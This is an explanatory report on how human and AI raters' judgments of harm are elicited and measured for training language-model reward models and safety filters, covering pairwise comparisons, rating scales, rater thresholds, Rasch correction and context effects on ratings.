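# Pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings for eliciting human judgments of harm

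## What harm judgments are used for and the two ways of asking for them

Language models can produce harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to someone who is considering suicide. Developers train their models to avoid such replies, which takes labeled examples. No instrument measures the harm in a text, so the labels have to start from human judgment. Developers pay raters, who may be crowdworkers, trained annotators or survey respondents, to judge replies. They can ask for these judgments in two ways. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies and picks the more harmful one. In an absolute rating, the rater judges a single reply with a yes or no, a category or a point on a scale.

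Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilograms in two weeks. Reply A describes a diet of 500 calories a day. Reply B describes the same diet and also recommends laxatives. A rater who is asked which reply is more harmful picks B. If the same rater is asked how harmful each reply is on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), they give A a 2 and B a 3.

The comparison gives the developer only the order of the two replies. The rater would have given the same answer whether they found A harmless and B slightly careless or thought neither should ever reach a user. There are 25 ways to rate two replies on a five-point scale, and the comparison is consistent with all ten that put B above A. The ratings narrow this down to one, which also gives the order. But they don't show what this rater means by a 2. Someone else with the same opinion of both diets might answer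 1 and 2, keeping the upper points for bomb recipes. Ratings can also tie, and a rater who gives both replies a 3 may still think one of them is worse, which the ratings won't show.

Both answers depend on the severity of a reply, meaning the amount of harm the rater perceives in it, which nobody can observe directly. Each rater also has a harm threshold, the severity above which they consider a reply harmful. A developer's written policy has a threshold too, which may differ from the rater's. The comparison doesn't show whether A or B is above any threshold, while the ratings show this only after someone has decided which point on the scale represents the threshold.

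### What the labels are for

Many harm labels are used to train a reward model, which scores how good a reply to a given prompt is. The developer has the chatbot write many replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, this shifts the chatbot towards safer output. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this method assumes that raters recognise good behaviour and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

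*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to train the reward model for each kind of label. With yes/no labels, developers train it as a classifier that predicts the probability of a yes. With ratings, they train it to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. With comparisons, they train it to score the preferred reply above the other, usually using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Most recent work trains reward models on comparisons alone, according to *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025).

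A ranking of replies is enough for a reward model if the developer only wants to push the chatbot towards better replies. A cost model is like a reward model, except that its score rises with harm. A developer who uses one to keep harm below a limit also has to know which score corresponds to that limit.

A filter (also called a "guard model" or "guardrail") blocks chatbot prompts or replies that look harmful. It has to decide whether to block each one, so it needs a cut-off from the start. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had human raters judge prompts on a four-point scale from safe to harmful, then collapsed the scale into a yes/no label to train a classifier. For 27.5% of the prompts, the new label contradicted the original one in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset.

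Where to put the cut-off is a separate decision, and the right place depends on the product. The filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and whoever deploys it chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On prompts from one public test set, ToxicChat, the largest version of the filter has an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, probably because the people who labelled the two test sets used different cut-offs. Ranking all the prompts from mildest to worst would not have settled where to start refusing, because a ranking gives only their order.

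Developers also use harm labels to measure how often a model does harm. If they only want to know whether a new version does less harm than the old one, a ranking is enough. To measure a rate, they need a cut-off for harm that stays the same between measurements. Raters must also make few mistakes, because the events being counted are rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warns that small differences in method can change such figures significantly. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and raters wrongly flag one in a hundred of the rest, they will count about eleven harmful replies per thousand, ten of them by mistake.

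### How developers collect them now

The large developers use both formats, sometimes in the same study. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared a new method of safety training with an older one. For each real user prompt, three to five reviewers saw two models' replies in random order. They judged helpfulness by picking the better reply or calling a tie, and safety by rating each reply separately from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), with both replies in view. They used their own judgment, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The researchers counted a 2 or a 3 as safe, which gave safety scores of 0.90 for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 0.85 for the older o3. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for a mix of tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation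 and adversarial testing.

AI raters, however, do a growing share of the judging. These are language models that follow written rules. In the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, one AI rater scores each reply for safety, from 0 (a severe or definite violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so if the safety score is 0, the reward is 0 however helpful the reply is. The safety score is an absolute rating on a continuous scale.

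Written rules also change what the labels are for. In the older approach, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns the policy only from those examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes the policy and the text together, so a developer can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph instead of relabelling the examples. OpenAI still used human judgments, first training its internal version of the tool by rewarding it for matching those of experts. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

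Qwen3Guard relied much more on models than on people to label its training set of over 1.19 million samples. Several Qwen models labelled the unlabelled data from written instructions, and the developers combined their answers by vote, using a small set of human labels as the reference. The combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on the human set. Sometimes a model writes the rules too. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) used a language model to draft a separate rubric for each test prompt and a second pass to check and repair it. *RUBAS* (2026) used such rubrics as the reward in training AI agents. In a comparison on 200 training examples, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than the model-written ones.

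When models do most of the labeling, people check samples and settle disputes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, takes its labels mainly from models, and three experts audit samples blind. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) relies far more on people. Two people label every item without AI help or seeing each other's answers, and a language model labels it as well. If they disagree, a lead annotator and a second model each propose a verdict, and three more people vote between the proposals without knowing which came from the model.

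### What makes a judgment good

Reliability is how consistent judgments are, either between raters or for the same rater at different times. It can be low for judgments of harm. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people from 30 demographic groups "How harmful do you find this?" about AI-generated images, on a five-point scale from not at all harmful to completely harmful. Inter-rater reliability was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately chosen images that trained raters disagreed about, so the figure is lower than an ordinary sample would give. Carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the groups differed systematically in how much harm they saw.

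Judgments are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, and they can be reliable without being valid. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven models to prompts already labeled as malicious or benign. The prompt labels agreed with labels on the replies in only 50.46% of cases, mostly because the models had answered malicious prompts safely. Even if raters agreed perfectly about which prompts are malicious, their labels would be a bad measure of the harm the models do.

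The literature on harm labels uses "calibration" in two senses. In the first, ratings are calibrated when a score means the same thing across raters, batches and prompts. Differences in scale use, meaning raters' habits in turning perceived severity into scale points, undermine this kind of calibration. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, mention raters who use only the ends of the scale and others who cluster their answers around certain scores. A rater who always scores one point higher than everyone else can be perfectly reliable and still uncalibrated in this sense.

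In the second sense, a filter is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often replies are actually harmful. For example, about 30% of the replies to which it gives a 30% chance of being harmful should be harmful. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) used a coarse version of this check. It sorted the combined verdicts of three filters into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, and found that the share of unsafe items rose with each level on a dataset with known labels. Calibration alone does not make a filter useful. In the data of Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 3.66% of the replies were harmful, so a filter that gave every reply a 3.66% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any two replies apart.

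### Scales, and agreement beyond chance

Harm ratings from 0 to 4 may form only an ordinal scale, on which the numbers give the order of the points, so a 3 is worse than a 2. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal differences, so going from 0 to 1 adds as much harm as going from 3 to 4. If the ratings are only ordinal, ranking replies by their average rating can depend on how the points are numbered. Suppose three raters give one reply 1, 1 and 4, and another reply 2, 2 and 3. The averages are 2 and 2.33, so the second reply looks worse. If the top point is relabelled as 6, the order of the points stays the same, but the first reply now averages 2.67 and looks worse.

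Agreement between raters can mislead because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Two people checked a sample of 1,050 replies for Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, and gave the same yes/no label to 92.57% of the replies. The first flagged 161 replies as harmful and the second flagged 103. Together with the agreement rate, these totals determine how many replies both flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many neither flagged.

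| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First rater: not harmful | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

The first rater flagged 15.3% of the replies and the second 9.8%. Had they done so at random, both would have flagged the same reply in 0.153 × 0.098 = 1.5% of cases and both would have passed it in 0.847 × 0.902 = 76.4%. Chance alone would have produced about 77.9% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

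κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9257 − 0.7787) / (1 − 0.7787) = 0.664

So 93% agreement becomes 0.66. Neither figure shows that 68 of the table's 78 disagreements run the same way, with the first rater flagging and the second not. This would be expected if the two raters perceived similar severity but the second had a higher harm threshold, though other explanations would also fit.

Kappa is sensitive to how rare the harmful label is, so the researchers also report a variant that fixes chance agreement at one half, which is 0.851 for the same two raters. Raw agreement is hard to interpret without the rate of each label. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Agreement of 74% would mean a kappa of 0.48 if they found half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.19 if they found one in five undesirable.

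On a scale with several points, plain kappa treats ratings of 1 and 2 as just as large a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev use a weighted version in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so the second disagreement counts sixteen times as much as the first. Chance agreement also differs between the formats. In a comparison with no option for a tie and with the replies in random order, two people who guess will agree half the time. On a five-point scale, they will agree a fifth of the time if they use the points equally often. Raw agreement of 60% thus corresponds to a kappa of 0.2 in the comparison and 0.5 on the scale.

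## How a rater arrives at an absolute rating of harm

Two raters who score a reply differently may disagree about how harmful it is, or only about what the numbers mean. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra and colleagues describe an AI-generated image for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", which 35 people rated from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). One person gave it a 0, four a 1, fourteen a 2, ten a 3 and six a 4. Of the 18 women, 11 chose a 3 or a 4, compared with 5 of the 17 men. The women may have found the image more harmful, or they may have had a lower threshold for giving a 3.

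### From perceived severity to a score

Mishra and colleagues keep these explanations apart by splitting a rating into two steps. First, rater j perceives a severity in item i:

V_ij = f_j(V_i)

Here V_i is the item's true severity, and the perception function f_j turns it into the severity that this rater perceives. Trained raters who follow the same guidelines should have roughly the same function, while crowdworkers each have their own, which depends on their experience. The rater then turns the perceived severity into a score S_ij, with a response function for each point k on the scale:

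M_jk(V_ij) = P(S_ij ≥ k | V_ij)

The probability that a rater rates a reply k or higher never falls as the reply's perceived severity rises. If a rater rates a reply 2 or higher with probability 0.7 and 3 or higher with probability 0.4, they rate it exactly 2 with probability 0.3.

In the simplest version, the rater is perfectly consistent, so each response function jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A yes/no label has one threshold, called the rater's harm threshold, and a five-point scale has four. Suppose two raters both perceive three replies as having severities of 1, 2 and 3, but their harm thresholds are 1.5 and 2.5.

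| Perceived severity | Rater with threshold 1.5 | Rater with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not harmful | not harmful |
| 2 | harmful | not harmful |
| 3 | harmful | harmful |

The two raters disagree on one label in three, so kappa is only 0.4. If they had compared the replies instead, they would have agreed on all three pairs, because a comparison doesn't involve the threshold. They would agree even if one perceived every reply as more severe than the other did, as long as each rater's perceived severity rises with true severity. But the comparisons wouldn't show that they disagree about the second reply.

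The labels don't show which step caused the disagreement. The second rater would give the same three answers if they perceived the harm of the replies as 0, 1 and 2 and had a harm threshold of 1.5.

### Extreme and middling raters

On a longer scale, raters can also space their thresholds differently. The three raters below all perceive the replies as 1, 2 and 3.

| Scale use | Thresholds for scores 1 to 4 | Scores for the three replies |
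|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Extreme | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 0, 4, 4 |
| Middling | 0, 0.5, 2.5, 4 | 2, 2, 3 |

The extreme rater can't express the difference between the second and third replies, and the middling rater can't express the difference between the first and second. Averaging the scores gives 1, 2.67 and 3.33, which is the right order. But the step from the first reply to the second looks two and a half times as large as the step from the second to the third, although all three raters perceive the steps as equal. Most of this distortion comes from the extreme rater, who has more influence on the average because they use larger numbers. Subtracting each rater's average score wouldn't help, since the extreme rater's scores for the first two replies would still be four points apart.

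The number of points on a scale can influence how raters use it. Mishra and colleagues associate an odd number with ratings that cluster in the middle, and an even number, which has no middle point, with forced choices and polarised answers.

### Do higher scores mean more harm?

Since nobody can observe severity, Mishra and colleagues check a rater's scores against yes/no verdicts. These verdicts come either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the rest of the crowd, whose scores the researchers convert to yes/no labels using each point of the scale in turn as the cutoff. They then calculate two metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1.

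Monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the scale means a higher chance of harm. For each score s, take its precision P(s), the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe. On a five-point scale, the metric is

MPA = (1/6) Σ_s Σ_{i<s} [P(s) − max_{j≤i} P(j)]

The metric compares each score's precision with the highest precision reached at or below each lower score. It adds up the differences, which are negative when the higher score's precision falls short, and divides the total by 6, the largest total possible on a five-point scale. If the precisions for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the metric is 0.60. If they are 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, so that scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same, it falls to 0.47.

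Weighted recall area measures whether the rater tells unsafe items from safe ones:

WRA = Σ_s P(score < s | safe) × P(score = s | unsafe)

This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is also how often pairwise comparisons derived from the ratings would be correct, counting ties as failures. A person who scores at random on a five-point scale can expect at most 0.4.

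A rater who gives half the items a 0 and the other half a 4, with precisions of 10% and 80%, has a WRA of 0.73. The first rater above has nearly the same WRA, 0.72, if they use all five points equally often. But the second rater's MPA is only 0.12, compared with 0.60 for the first. A low MPA can therefore mean that a rater sees severity differently from the reference, or only that they avoid the middle of the scale. The researchers recommend looking at the distribution of scores to find out which.

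Mishra and colleagues also simulated 30 raters scoring 1,000 items. When the raters gave some items lower scores than they deserved, WRA fell while MPA hardly changed. When they gave 0 to everything except the severe items and assigned those the higher scores at random, MPA fell and WRA stayed about the same. The results were similar on scales of 7 to 25 points, so adding points to a scale doesn't help if raters use them arbitrarily.

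The researchers then applied the metrics to image ratings that Rastogi and colleagues had collected from 30 demographic groups. They treated each group's most common score for an image as that group's answer. With the trained raters as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to other groups'. These groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others did, but their finer distinctions didn't match the guidelines. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, the Black groups had the lowest values on both metrics. So which groups look unresponsive depends on whose judgment is used as the reference. The researchers suggest that the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does.

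The kind of harm made more difference than the group. The table shows the range across ten broad groups defined by ethnicity, age or gender, with the trained raters as the reference.

| Kind of image | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.34–0.52 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Violent | 0.25–0.31 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Biased | 0.18–0.29 | 0.46–0.54 |

The lowest-scoring group on sexual images still scores higher than the highest-scoring group on the other two kinds. For bias, the ratings are not far above what random scoring could achieve, which the researchers attribute to bias being harder to judge objectively. Some differences between groups are too small to interpret. For example, the researchers single out Latinx and Black raters as the most responsive to bias, but the combined score is 0.296 for Black raters and 0.294 for white raters, with confidence intervals of about ±0.01.

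A second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Raters who considered religion important had a lower MPA than the rest of the crowd, as did LGBTQ+ raters. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, possibly because they were the most active users of the sites the comments came from and so knew the slang better. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups that score low.

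### Separating the rater from the text

A developer who wants one score per reply has to account for differences in raters' thresholds. Educational testing has long had the same problem, because a pupil's mark depends on the essay, the question and the examiner. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates such influences separately. The many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre developed in the late 1980s, includes the examiner as one of them.

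The historical case for harm is the Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, used this version of the model:

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k−1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that rater j chooses answer k over the one just below it. These log-odds rise with θ_n, the hatefulness of comment n, and fall with δ_i, α_j and τ_k. δ_i is the difficulty of question i, which is high if only very hateful comments meet the question's criterion. α_j is the rater's threshold, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the one below.

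The literature calls α_j the rater's "severity", which can mislead because the term only makes sense when high marks are good. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of model to the quality of summaries, where a rater with a high α_j is a harsh critic. On a hate speech scale, a rater with a high α_j rarely finds anything hateful, and a strict rater, who flags readily, has a low α_j.

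For the two raters with thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5, the model replaces the sharp jump with a probability. With one yes/no question and δ and τ both 0, the first rater calls the reply of severity 2 harmful with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.38. For the reply of severity 3, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.62. The first rater's odds of saying "harmful" are about 2.7 times the second's for every reply. Because this ratio is constant, the model can estimate it from replies both have rated and remove it from the scores.

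If two people never rate the same comments, and no chain of other raters connects them, one person's low scores could come from either a high threshold or a mild batch of comments. Kennedy and colleagues designed the labeling to avoid this problem. They collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, picked about 50,000 with an emphasis on likely hate speech and its opposites, and recruited 11,143 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater received 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments that each went to four raters, and six were anchors from a small reference set that ranged from support for a group to calls for genocide. Each anchor received 500 to 1,200 ratings. No two points in the resulting network were more than six links apart, and every rater saw comments from across the range.

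The researchers asked ten questions of increasing gravity about a comment, rather than only whether it was hate speech. The estimated difficulties were roughly in the expected order, from −2.62 for negative sentiment through −0.94 for insult and 0.61 for dehumanisation to 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide. One of the ten was a conventional hate speech question with the answers yes, no and unclear, and raters' agreement on it correlated at only 0.60 with the final score. Everyone may agree that both a slur and a call for murder are hate speech, so the share of people who say yes doesn't show which is worse.

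The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94, which means that differences between comments account for about 94% of the variation, and measurement error for the rest. This is much higher than the usual agreement figures for harm labels, but it measures something else. Under this model, two raters with different thresholds should give different answers, so disagreement between them doesn't count against the scores as long as each rater is consistent. Some of the researchers' choices also favored a high figure. They had chosen comments across a wide range, which makes them easier to tell apart, and had removed almost a third of the raters. They also expect that reliability would be estimated more accurately by a model that allows for dependence between different raters' answers about the same comment.

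The scores separated neighbouring levels less well. Kennedy and colleagues had defined eight levels of speech in advance, but on average the reference comments for hostility scored close to those for dehumanisation, and those for violence scored close to those for genocide. The researchers considered merging the two levels in each pair.

### How many points, and what to call them

Most of the ten questions had five possible answers, often ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Kennedy and colleagues chose this format partly so that raters could express uncertainty, which a yes/no label doesn't allow. But this makes the answers ambiguous. A rater who chooses "agree" rather than "strongly agree" when asked whether a comment dehumanises a group may find it mildly dehumanising, or may find it very dehumanising but be unsure they understood it.

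Analysts can use the Rasch model to check whether raters distinguish all the points on a scale. The thresholds τ_k should rise along the scale, since "strongly agree" should require greater severity than "agree". If the thresholds are out of order, at least one answer is not the most likely choice at any severity, and analysts usually merge it with a neighbour. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a coding of the hate speech data that improved the scale for human raters. Only sentiment and respect kept all five points. Insult and attack were reduced to four points and humiliation to three. The questions on inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide and hate speech in general became yes/no questions.

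The questions that kept their scale points ask about degree, such as how respectful a comment is. The questions that lost most of their points mainly ask whether something is present, and it is hard to say how disagreeing that a comment calls for mass killing differs from strongly disagreeing. So the right number of points seems to depend on the question, at least for these raters.

High agreement among raters doesn't rule out this problem. Sachdeva and Boudol also gave the original questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the violence question, the thresholds were in no sensible order, yet the models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa) of 0.758.

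The wording of the points on a scale can also affect the rating. Kennedy and colleagues consider their agree/disagree answer options inherently subjective. They expect more concrete options to bring raters' thresholds closer together, but did not test this. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ruddit* that category labels such as "abusive", "hateful" and "offensive but not hate speech" overlap, so raters who perceive a comment the same way may still pick different labels.

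### What a correction for strictness leaves out

A Rasch correction gives each rater one number, which moves all of their thresholds up or down together. The extreme and middling raters above space their thresholds differently, so no such shift will make their scores match. Kennedy and colleagues dealt with unusual scale use by removing raters whose answers were much noisier or much more uniform than the model predicted. They also removed people who rarely noticed that a comment was about an identity group, rushed the survey or had an extreme threshold, among other reasons. This left 7,619 of the 11,143 raters.

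Such a filter may remove real disagreement as well as careless ratings. The model assumes that everyone perceives severity on the same scale. Mishra and colleagues object that it therefore treats a rater who orders the items differently as a source of error, even if that rater is perfectly consistent. Their own metrics don't assume a common scale, but they also don't produce a corrected score for each item.

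A rater's threshold also varies with the kind of comment. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) estimated two thresholds for each of 4,276 raters from the same project, one for comments about Black people and one for comments about white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the comment was about Black people, after adjusting for how hateful it was. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97, which is almost no difference. Ratios also varied with politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, and they varied widely within every group. A single α_j averages over these differences, so a comment's corrected score still depends partly on who rated it. Giving each rater a separate threshold for every target group would take far more than 26 comments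 per person. Most of the individual differences the study estimated were not statistically significant.

Language models have the same problem. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models they tested flagged hatefulness more readily overall than the median human. Relative to that overall strictness, the models applied the general hate speech label more readily and mostly identified dehumanisation, violence or genocide less readily. Thresholds can also change during the work, for instance with the other items in a batch. When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

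The correction also can't detect strictness that all raters share. Only the difference θ_n − α_j affects the answers, so if every comment were one unit more hateful and every rater's threshold one unit higher, the data would look the same. A corrected score is therefore relative to the people who took part, in this case Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and it doesn't establish where on the scale unacceptable speech begins.

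It is debatable whether differences in strictness should be removed. Kennedy and colleagues call them "survey interpretation bias" and subtract them. Sachdeva and colleagues, who include Kennedy, avoid the word "bias" because there is no agreed true label for a rater to deviate from. They call the differences "sensitivities" and argue that people in a targeted group have experience that others lack. They suggest training majority-group raters to be more sensitive, since leaving the work to the targeted groups would put the burden on them. But they don't endorse every sensitivity, and they reject the kind that favours white supremacy. Deciding which sensitivities to keep is a moral judgment that the model can't make.

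Some of the differences surely come from the way people use numbers. But a high threshold and a milder perception can produce identical answers, as the second rater in the first example shows, so we can't tell from the ratings alone how much is a difference of opinion. Removing the raters' thresholds makes sense when a developer wants to know which of two replies is worse, because otherwise the result depends on who rated which reply. A developer who wants to know how many people would object to a reply still needs the thresholds. If two raters have thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5, a reply of severity 2 is harmful to the first and acceptable to the second, and the developer can't tell this from a corrected score of 2 without the thresholds.

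## How the surrounding items shift absolute ratings

A rater's thresholds also depend on the other items in the batch. Someone who has spent an hour reading bomb-making instructions may give the 500-calorie diet a 1, but might have given it a 3 after an hour of cake recipes. The psychologist Allen Parducci demonstrated this effect in 1968 by asking students to rate how wrong various acts were. They judged the same acts more harshly in a list of mild misdeeds than in a list of grave ones.

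In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had 81 students rate 16 of Parducci's acts from 1 (not particularly bad or wrong) to 9 (extremely evil). Keeping a dime found in a phone booth averaged 1.2, pocketing the tip that another customer had left for the waitress 5.2, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog 8.1. The standard deviation was 0.7 for the dime and 2.0 for the tip, partly because ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary. But developers most need raters to judge middle items like the tip consistently, because the harm threshold usually lies there.

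### Range and rank

Parducci's explanation, range-frequency theory, is that people judge an item by its position among the items they have seen:

J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the mildest item in the batch to 1 for the worst. F is its position in the ranking, measured as the share of the other items that are milder. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts compared with the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating is 1 + 6J.

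Suppose w is 0.5 and a reply has a severity of 4. The table shows its rating in a mild batch and in a grave one.

| Severities in the batch | R | F | J | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 1, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.75 |

In the mild batch, the reply lies three quarters of the way from 1 to 5 and is worse than three of the other four replies. In the grave batch, it lies a third of the way from 1 to 10 and is worse than only one of the others. The same text gets half the rating it got in the mild batch.

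Within each batch, the ratings put the replies in the right order because R and F both rise with severity. But if a developer merges the batches, the reply of severity 8 in the grave batch, rated 4.83, looks less harmful than the reply of severity 4 in the mild batch. A rater who compared these two directly would see both in the same context and should pick the reply of severity 8 as more harmful.

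The formula doesn't show whether the context changes how severe a reply seems or only which number the rater gives it. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* offers some evidence that perception changes too. People rated how similar colours were, without naming them, and their ratings differed between a group that saw two colour categories equally often and a group that saw one of them 90% of the time. It is unclear whether the same holds for harm.

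The order of the items also affects ratings. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. People who judged a graver act first often condemned a lesser one just as strongly, although the theory would predict that the lesser act looks milder after the graver one. People who judged the lesser act first readily condemned the graver one more. This may be because calling an act less bad can feel like excusing it. Geiser (2022) found the same pattern in prison sentences, which were more alike for two crimes when people sentenced the worse one first. A rater who scores the worst reply first may therefore score the others too high, so a developer who wants ratings of two replies should randomise which comes first.

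### Ratings without a batch

A rater who sees a single item still needs something to judge it against. Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026) ran nine experiments on this problem in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*. On ordinary labelled scales, people could rate a prank involving humiliation as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even more immoral.

According to Chituc's (2025) summary of the study, the ratings put the war crime above the prank only when people saw both, not when different people rated each act. Someone who says they have a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger than the house, because "big" means big for a dog. Similarly, people who see only one act presumably judge it against other acts of its kind, so a high rating means "bad for a prank" in one case and "bad for a war crime" in the other.

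The absurd result disappeared with magnitude estimation, in which people say how many times more or less severe an act is than a stated benchmark. People rated the war crime as worse whether they judged the acts together or apart. If the benchmark is a stolen wallet, a prank might be twice as bad and a massacre thousands of times as bad. Because both ratings refer to the same wallet, people don't have to guess which acts the scale is meant to cover. Magnitude estimation also has no maximum rating, which leaves room for the massacre. Since it differs from an ordinary scale in both ways, adding only a benchmark to a five-point scale might not work as well.

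Chituc, Crockett and Scholl also revisited a recent study of moral luck, or whether people should be blamed for outcomes they couldn't control. When they replaced the rating scale with magnitude estimation, they reached essentially the opposite conclusion.

Developers risk the same mistake if they split harm labeling by topic. Suppose one team rates insults and another rates advice about weapons, both from 0 to 4. A 3 from the first team may mean that a reply is harsh compared with other insults, but a filter trained on the pooled ratings would learn that it is as harmful as weapons advice rated 3. Even excellent agreement within each team would not reveal the problem.

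### When harmful replies become rare

Context can also shift slowly, as a model improves. Suppose raters see nine replies with severities from 1 to 9. A reply of severity 5 is in the middle of both the range and the ranking, so with w at 0.5 it gets a 4 on the seven-point scale. The developer then trains the model, and the next nine replies have severities of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The range hasn't changed, but the reply of severity 5 is now worse than six of the other eight, so its rating rises to 4.75. If the developer counts anything above 4.5 as harmful, a reply of severity 5 now counts as harmful when it didn't before.

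Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found such a shift in yes/no judgments. In their basic experiment, people saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some people, the share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. People for whom the share stayed constant didn't change their answers.

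The last of the seven studies comes closest to labeling harm. The researchers wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on human volunteers and had 361 people on Mechanical Turk rate whether each should be allowed, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). They sorted the proposals by average rating into ethical (above 6), ambiguous (above 4 and up to 6) and unethical (4 or below). One ambiguous proposal was to give people an itch-causing plant described as a remedy for itching.

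Then 84 Harvard students played the role of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals each. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%, or roughly three of the last 72. By the end, these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the group with a constant share was not. The Mechanical Turk raters had, on average, leaned towards allowing the ambiguous proposals, so the students were becoming stricter about studies that most people would tolerate.

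In the dot task, the shift persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also appeared when the change was abrupt, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. But the researchers tried these variations only on dots, so the results don't show that a warning would fail for ethical judgments. The students also had no written policy to apply. A rater checking whether a reply names a specific dose of a drug may drift less than one deciding whether the reply is harmful.

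Some later work limits the finding. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites studies of body size in which the shift appeared for judgments of women but not of men, which is hard to explain if the shift is an automatic response to frequency. The result for women may also be less firm than it looks. *Report #11* (Svoboda and Metskas, 2024), which reports a rerun of one of these studies, criticises the original paper for not discussing how non-significant results on two of its hypotheses affected its claims.

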